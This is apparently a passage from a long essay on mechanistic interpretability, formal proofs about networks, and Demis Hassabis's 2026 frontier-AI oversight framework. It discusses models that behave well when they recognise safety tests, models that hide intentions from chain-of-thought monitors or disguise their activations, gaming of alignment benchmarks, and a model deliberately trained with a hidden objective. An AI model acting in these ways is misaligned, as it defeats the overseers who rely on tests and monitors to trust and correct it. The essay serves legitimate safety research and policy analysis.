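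That knowledge reduces the number of cases a proof has to check. For an input such as 12, 50, 7, 31, Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this design must give the right answer if it does so on a set of simpler inputs. These keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 31, and fill the other places with at most one other number from the original, as in 50, 12, 12, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31. A proof then has to check combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³, or about 262,000, with a few variants of each.

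This saving weakens the guarantee. If the network fails on any of the simpler inputs, the proof has to count the original input as a failure too, even if the network gets it right. Proofs that avoid looping over three numbers are even shorter, but their guarantees are weaker still.

| Proof strategy | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy guaranteed (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
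| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Avoid looping over three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the adjustment described below | 2 million | 34.9% |

The adjustment deals with sums. One can estimate the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) with little computation by minimising the two parts separately, but then y may take one value in f and another in g, which no real input allows. Gross and colleagues moved the average effect of y from g into f, so that most of y's effect was calculated using a single value of y. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy on these networks with about the same amount of computation.

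Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs used more knowledge of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter when the simplified description fitted the network better. The study thus gives one way to tell whether an explanation is good enough, a question the 2017 review left open. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns the worst performance consistent with them. A plausible but false explanation of the network will yield a poor guarantee.

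Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toy models and that the proofs taught them nothing strikingly new. They also ran into a problem that gets worse as networks grow. Every simplification leaves a small error. These errors may largely cancel in a real network, but someone who doesn't know why has to assume they combine in the worst possible way.

### Larger networks and harder properties

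A 2026 follow-up, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), contains the arithmetic of that problem. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kεₗ₋₁ + τₗ,

where τₗ is the new error from that layer and K is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input. With invented but unremarkable values, K = 2 and τ = 0.01, the bound after 20 layers exceeds 10,000. The aim of the follow-up was to stop writing each proof by hand. It derives one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single list of features. For a language model of 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds within single layers of one kind and none for the model as a whole.

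Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, got further by changing the network. The task was to decide whether a piece of text needs a single or a double closing quotation mark, and the model was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Somani removed an operation that is awkward to verify, replaced learned attention heads with short programs and retrained only the parts attached to those programs. A solver then proved that the resulting circuit gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Checking this and three other properties took about a minute. The approach did not work on a very similar task with brackets, because an exact account needed all 144 attention heads. The quotation-mark proof applies to the rebuilt model, not the original. Changing a network to make it easier to verify reverses the order Hassabis described at MIT, in which engineers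 build the artefact first and scientists then work out what it does.

Formal methods can also test interpretability tools. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that replacing words with synonyms can change which features of a sparse autoencoder are most active. In their example, the swap would make a request about culturing a pathogen look like one about workplace culture to an auditor reading the features. They then proved limits on how far an autoencoder can deviate from the activations it describes under such swaps. Retraining one autoencoder for GPT-2 tightened the limit by about 90%, yet only two or three of its 20 strongest features were certain to stay among the strongest. Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of single-synonym swaps. Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately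 because their verifiers cannot yet handle a whole model.

None of this comes close to guaranteeing how a leading AI system will behave. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current techniques could not give strong assurances about such behavior, though it supported further work on the techniques.

Sutskever had argued at MIT that neural networks are so complex that we are unlikely to find a theory with the predictive precision of physics. He added that looser theory is already very useful. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more hopeful, but it still describes mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science". Sutskever's remark counts against short proofs, which depend on the network having a structure simple enough for someone to find and state. It doesn't rule out proofs altogether, because a proof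 about one fixed network needs no general theory, and running all 16.8 million inputs needed no theory at all.

Better automated provers would help find proofs, and they have improved enormously since 2024, but even a flawless proof would give false assurance if the formal statement it proves doesn't mean what was intended. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications often have the wrong meaning, even though their syntax is usually correct.

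Deception is a particularly hard case. "Never lie" is harder to write in mathematics than "output the largest of four numbers" because a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black box. Interpretability would therefore have to supply part of the specification as well as shorten the proof. The obvious candidate is a probe that reads a network's beliefs, though the AlphaZero studies showed that a successful probe establishes little about what a network uses. A proof that a system never contradicts its probe would rule out lying only if the probe read those beliefs correctly.

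## Interpretability in his later safety proposals and in his laboratory's work

In 2025 and 2026 Hassabis continued to argue that people need to understand AI systems much better than they do. But his most detailed policy proposal from those years relies on testing how systems behave and reading what they write, and does not include interpretability.

### What he asked for before July 2026

Hassabis told TIME in 2025 that he worried mainly about misuse by people and the growing autonomy of the systems themselves. He said the second raised the problem of how to stay in control of such systems, understand them and "interpret what they're doing". When TIME asked whether AI systems would seek power or deceive people by default, he answered that researchers did not know enough to quantify the risk and should work it out ahead of time. That June he told WIRED that mechanistic interpretability was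 a growing area of research.

In a conversation with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, published as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Hassabis said that researchers should first use the scientific method to learn an AI system's limitations, capabilities and risks. They should then use that knowledge to choose guardrails, and study the guardrails too. He contrasted this with "building first and asking questions later". He had said at MIT that engineers have to build an AI system before anyone can study it, so he presumably objects to builders who never ask the questions.

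Hassabis made his strongest recent statement about interpretability in April 2026 at AI Ascent, an event held by the investment firm Sequoia. According to ChainCatcher's *Sequoia Interview with Hassabis* (2026), a transcript that appears to have been translated into Chinese and back, he predicted that the analysis of AI systems would become an engineering science of its own. He expected the systems to become as complex as the human brain, and said mechanistic interpretability was only the beginning of what researchers would need.

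In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis called AI an object worthy of study in itself, "almost a new field", though he did not name interpretability. Ideally, he said, AGI would have come out of something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with the best researchers criticising one another's ideas and "understanding each step that we took". He guessed that this might have delayed AGI by ten years. In the actual race, he said, a company that takes longer to make a system safe falls behind one that doesn't, and "the pace of the progress is running ahead of the understanding of it".

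### The July 2026 framework

Hassabis repeated that complaint a few weeks later in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay he first posted on X. He wrote that advances at the frontier "are outpacing our understanding of the technology". He proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the funding, and independent technical experts would sit on its board.

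Under his plan, a model that scores above certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks counts as a frontier model, and its developer shares it for review up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the assessment had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass it before deployment in the American market. The examiners would measure dangerous capabilities, for instance in cybersecurity and biology. For agents, they could look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. They would also check for good practices, such as generating "human-readable output tokens to understand model reasoning".

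That last phrase is the only one in the list of checks that concerns how a model reaches its answers. A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when asked, which is the right measure if the worry is misuse, but it gives much less information about what the system will do when nobody is directing it. Hassabis mentions neither interpretability nor formal proof in the essay, though he told Patel in 2024 that he ideally wanted proofs.

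He may have changed his mind. By July 2026 his laboratory's interpretability team had published disappointing results and given up its most ambitious goal. Two of the laboratory's senior safety researchers were also arguing for readable reasoning, which the essay did include. But the Sequoia talk took place only three months earlier, and nothing in it suggests he had lost interest. He had taken a similar position on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, when he was urging friends in computational neuroscience to turn to large models.

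Another possibility is that he listed what examiners could test now. A regulator needs a procedure that ends in a pass or a fail, and interpretability does not yet offer one. At Stanford he had said that leading scientists would not agree on even a short list of checks, which is a reason to begin with the least controversial. This explanation also fits his earlier willingness to settle for empirical bounds. It accounts well for the capability evaluations but less well for the deception tests, which also lack an agreed method.

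Hassabis may have left interpretability out of the essay partly because of its intended readers. The essay is mostly about institutions, funding and competition, and it describes no technical method in detail. He asks frontier laboratories to provide "sufficient resourcing for safety and security research", which could easily include interpretability. He had also left it out of the 2017 summary of the *Neuron* review on DeepMind's website, which was for a general audience. His public remarks since July have also been aimed at policymakers. In October, The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported his call for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities.

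Hassabis was most likely writing for policymakers about tests that could start soon. This reading doesn't assume that he changed his mind without saying so, and it fits with his calling analysis a young science in April and leaving it out of a regulator's checklist in July. Even so, a standards body built to this plan could certify a model without anyone having examined its internal workings.

### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

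Google DeepMind's interpretability team had meanwhile been testing how useful its tools were in practice. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to a language model. The hard part was detecting it in prompts unlike those in the training data, since people who want to misuse a model keep inventing new ways of asking.

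Sparse autoencoders seemed well suited to detecting harmful intent. A probe trained directly on the activations might learn something superficial about its examples, such as their phrasing. If an autoencoder had isolated a feature for harmful intent, a detector built on that feature should work on new prompts regardless of their phrasing.

Instead, ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features fit them and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues suspected that their autoencoders' training data included too little conversation, so they trained some specially on chat data, which closed about half the gap. They made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and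 suggested that the field had invested too much in them, though they kept them as one tool among others.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including two members of the Google DeepMind team, ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They used 113 classification datasets and made the task harder in four ways: few training examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Autoencoder probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets. But adding them to a toolkit from which the researchers chose the best method for each dataset brought no consistent gain. Autoencoders also looked promising for finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

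The researchers' own summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, questions the field's practice of judging autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild a network's activations. Newer autoencoders are more accurate, but this may be a poor guide to whether their features are useful for anything else.

These results count against autoencoders more than against interpretability as a whole. The linear probes that outperformed them also read a network's internal activations, so their success supports studying those activations. Autoencoders are the more ambitious method because they do not require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for, which matters for safety. Smith and colleagues could train a probe because they had labelled examples of harmful prompts, but nobody has labelled examples of the ways a future system might deceive its developers. Kantamneni and colleagues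 accept that autoencoders may be useful on tasks they did not try, and the obvious candidate is finding something unexpected.

### The pragmatic turn and the limits of detection

The team explained its wider change of direction on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, whose first author is the team's leader, Neel Nanda. The team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering", the attempt to recover a network's whole algorithm, to working on problems whose solution would directly help AGI go well. Researchers using this approach pick a task that stands in for the real problem, try the simplest method first, and use a more complicated one only if it does better.

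In one of the team's examples, researchers at Anthropic worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was behaving well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. They found directions in its activations associated with this recognition, suppressed them and repeated the tests, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The method was crude and explained little about how the model worked, but it made a behavioural test harder to pass just by recognising it as a test. Examiners could use the same method in the deception tests in Hassabis's framework, where the main difficulty is that a model may know it is being tested.

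The new approach also answers part of the microprocessor objection. Jonas and Kording wanted an engineer's explanation of the chip, but the pragmatic researchers ask only whether a method helps with a task that someone can score, which makes it easier to notice when a method doesn't work. They also give up, at least for now, the kind of understanding Hassabis wanted when he talked to Patel about following an advanced system's concepts.

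Nanda had set out his doubts in May 2025 in a personal essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Some researchers had argued that a clever enough system could fake any behaviour, so only inspection of its internals could be trusted. Nanda agrees that behavioural tests have this weakness but thinks inspection has serious weaknesses too. The tools make errors, and they leave part of every network unexplained. Above all, finding a sign of deception is much easier than establishing that there is none, because the deception may be in the part the tools have missed. A very capable system might also learn to disguise its internal states. He doubts that any current line of research, including interpretability, will give highly reliable assurance about systems much smarter than people.

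He works on it anyway because an unreliable check still helps when it is one of several. Suppose a behavioural test, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, and a probe on its activations each miss 20% of deceptive acts. If their misses are independent, all three fail together only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same acts, the figure is still 20%. An added check therefore helps most when it fails for different reasons from the others. A model that detects signs of monitoring may behave well and also write innocent-looking reasoning, which would defeat the first two checks at once. The probe might still work, since the model would have to disguise its activations as well.

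Nanda also values interpretability for investigating odd behaviour after someone has noticed it. He told Wiblin on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that the field is an attempt at "the biology of AI". Training, like evolution, makes many small adjustments that improve performance, with no pressure to make the result understandable to people. Biologists have few laws as neat as those of physics, but they have still learned to do a great deal. Hassabis's comparison with neuroscience also supports the expectation that interpretability can be useful without complete understanding, because neuroscientists can treat some disorders without a full account of the brain.

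The team's change of direction may not have been Hassabis's own. He led Google DeepMind when the team published these results, but he is not an author of any of them, and he described mechanistic interpretability as a beginning four months after the team announced the change. Koray Kavukcuoglu has since taken over the laboratory, according to the title of The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*.

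### Reading what a model writes

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who lead safety work at Google DeepMind, argue for keeping this text readable in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started for ideas about AGI. They say the text lets people see some of the model's reasoning and watch for scheming and deception.

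Both had also signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from rival laboratories and outside institutes. The reasoning a model writes out can be expected to be informative because the model can do only a limited amount of computation in producing each token. To solve a longer problem, it has to store intermediate results somewhere, and the obvious place is the text it has already written, which it reads again before producing the next token. A long and complicated plan to deceive someone would probably leave traces in that text.

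This makes the chain of thought more useful than the explanations Hassabis imagined in 2024, when he compared an AI system to a grandmaster explaining a move after the game. The model writes the text while it works, and the text affects the answer. The text can still be incomplete or misleading, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. But monitoring the text takes little effort, because a second model can read every line and nobody has to work out what thousands of activations mean.

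Developers could lose this advantage without intending to. If they penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out of the text but still act on them. A new design might also pass intermediate results along as activations instead of readable text. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider how each design and training decision affects how well a model can be monitored.

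By September 2026, the problem had become practical. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reported that safety researchers were concerned that OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the position paper that asked developers to disclose such changes. In "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

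This strengthens the case for internal analysis, because a model that writes nothing down still has activations. It also exposes a gap in Hassabis's framework, since an examiner could confirm that a model produces readable tokens, as he proposes, and still miss important reasoning that the model does without them. The examiner would also have to test whether the answer depends on the text, for example by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes, much as an ablation removes part of a model to test whether its output depends on that part.

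### Whether these checks are strong enough

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is about outside auditing in general, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to game them. If she is right, the deception tests in Hassabis's plan would have the authority of a federal standard before anyone knew how to interpret a passing result.

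Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, is stricter than Hassabis about readable reasoning and holds that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. Hassabis lists readable reasoning only as an example of good practice and does not say whether a model without it would fail.

The review's timing is a further weakness, because it would take place shortly before release, whereas a system that helps to build its successor does so inside the laboratory, perhaps for months beforehand. Hassabis writes that the world will need safeguards to keep control of "recursively self-improving systems". He had also talked to Patel about studying risky systems in isolation, which would have to begin well before the last 30 days before release.

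The best answer to these objections is that he designed the framework to change. The body would revise its tests about once a quarter and write some that the laboratories had never seen, which would make the tests harder to game. The assessment would become compulsory only after it had proved effective, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger grew. Waiting for interpretability to mature would leave the laboratories without a common outside check in the meantime. A well-funded body that examined every leading laboratory's models would also be in a good position to develop the methods that Cotra finds missing.

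The standards body could start by trying its deception tests on models with a known secret. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did something similar at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, none of which knew the goal, to investigate the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. The experiment doesn't show that internal analysis explains the three teams' success, because a simple search of the training data was also very effective. But it suggests that an examiner's success depends heavily on access, and Hassabis does not specify whether "sharing" a model with the standards body would include its weights and training data.
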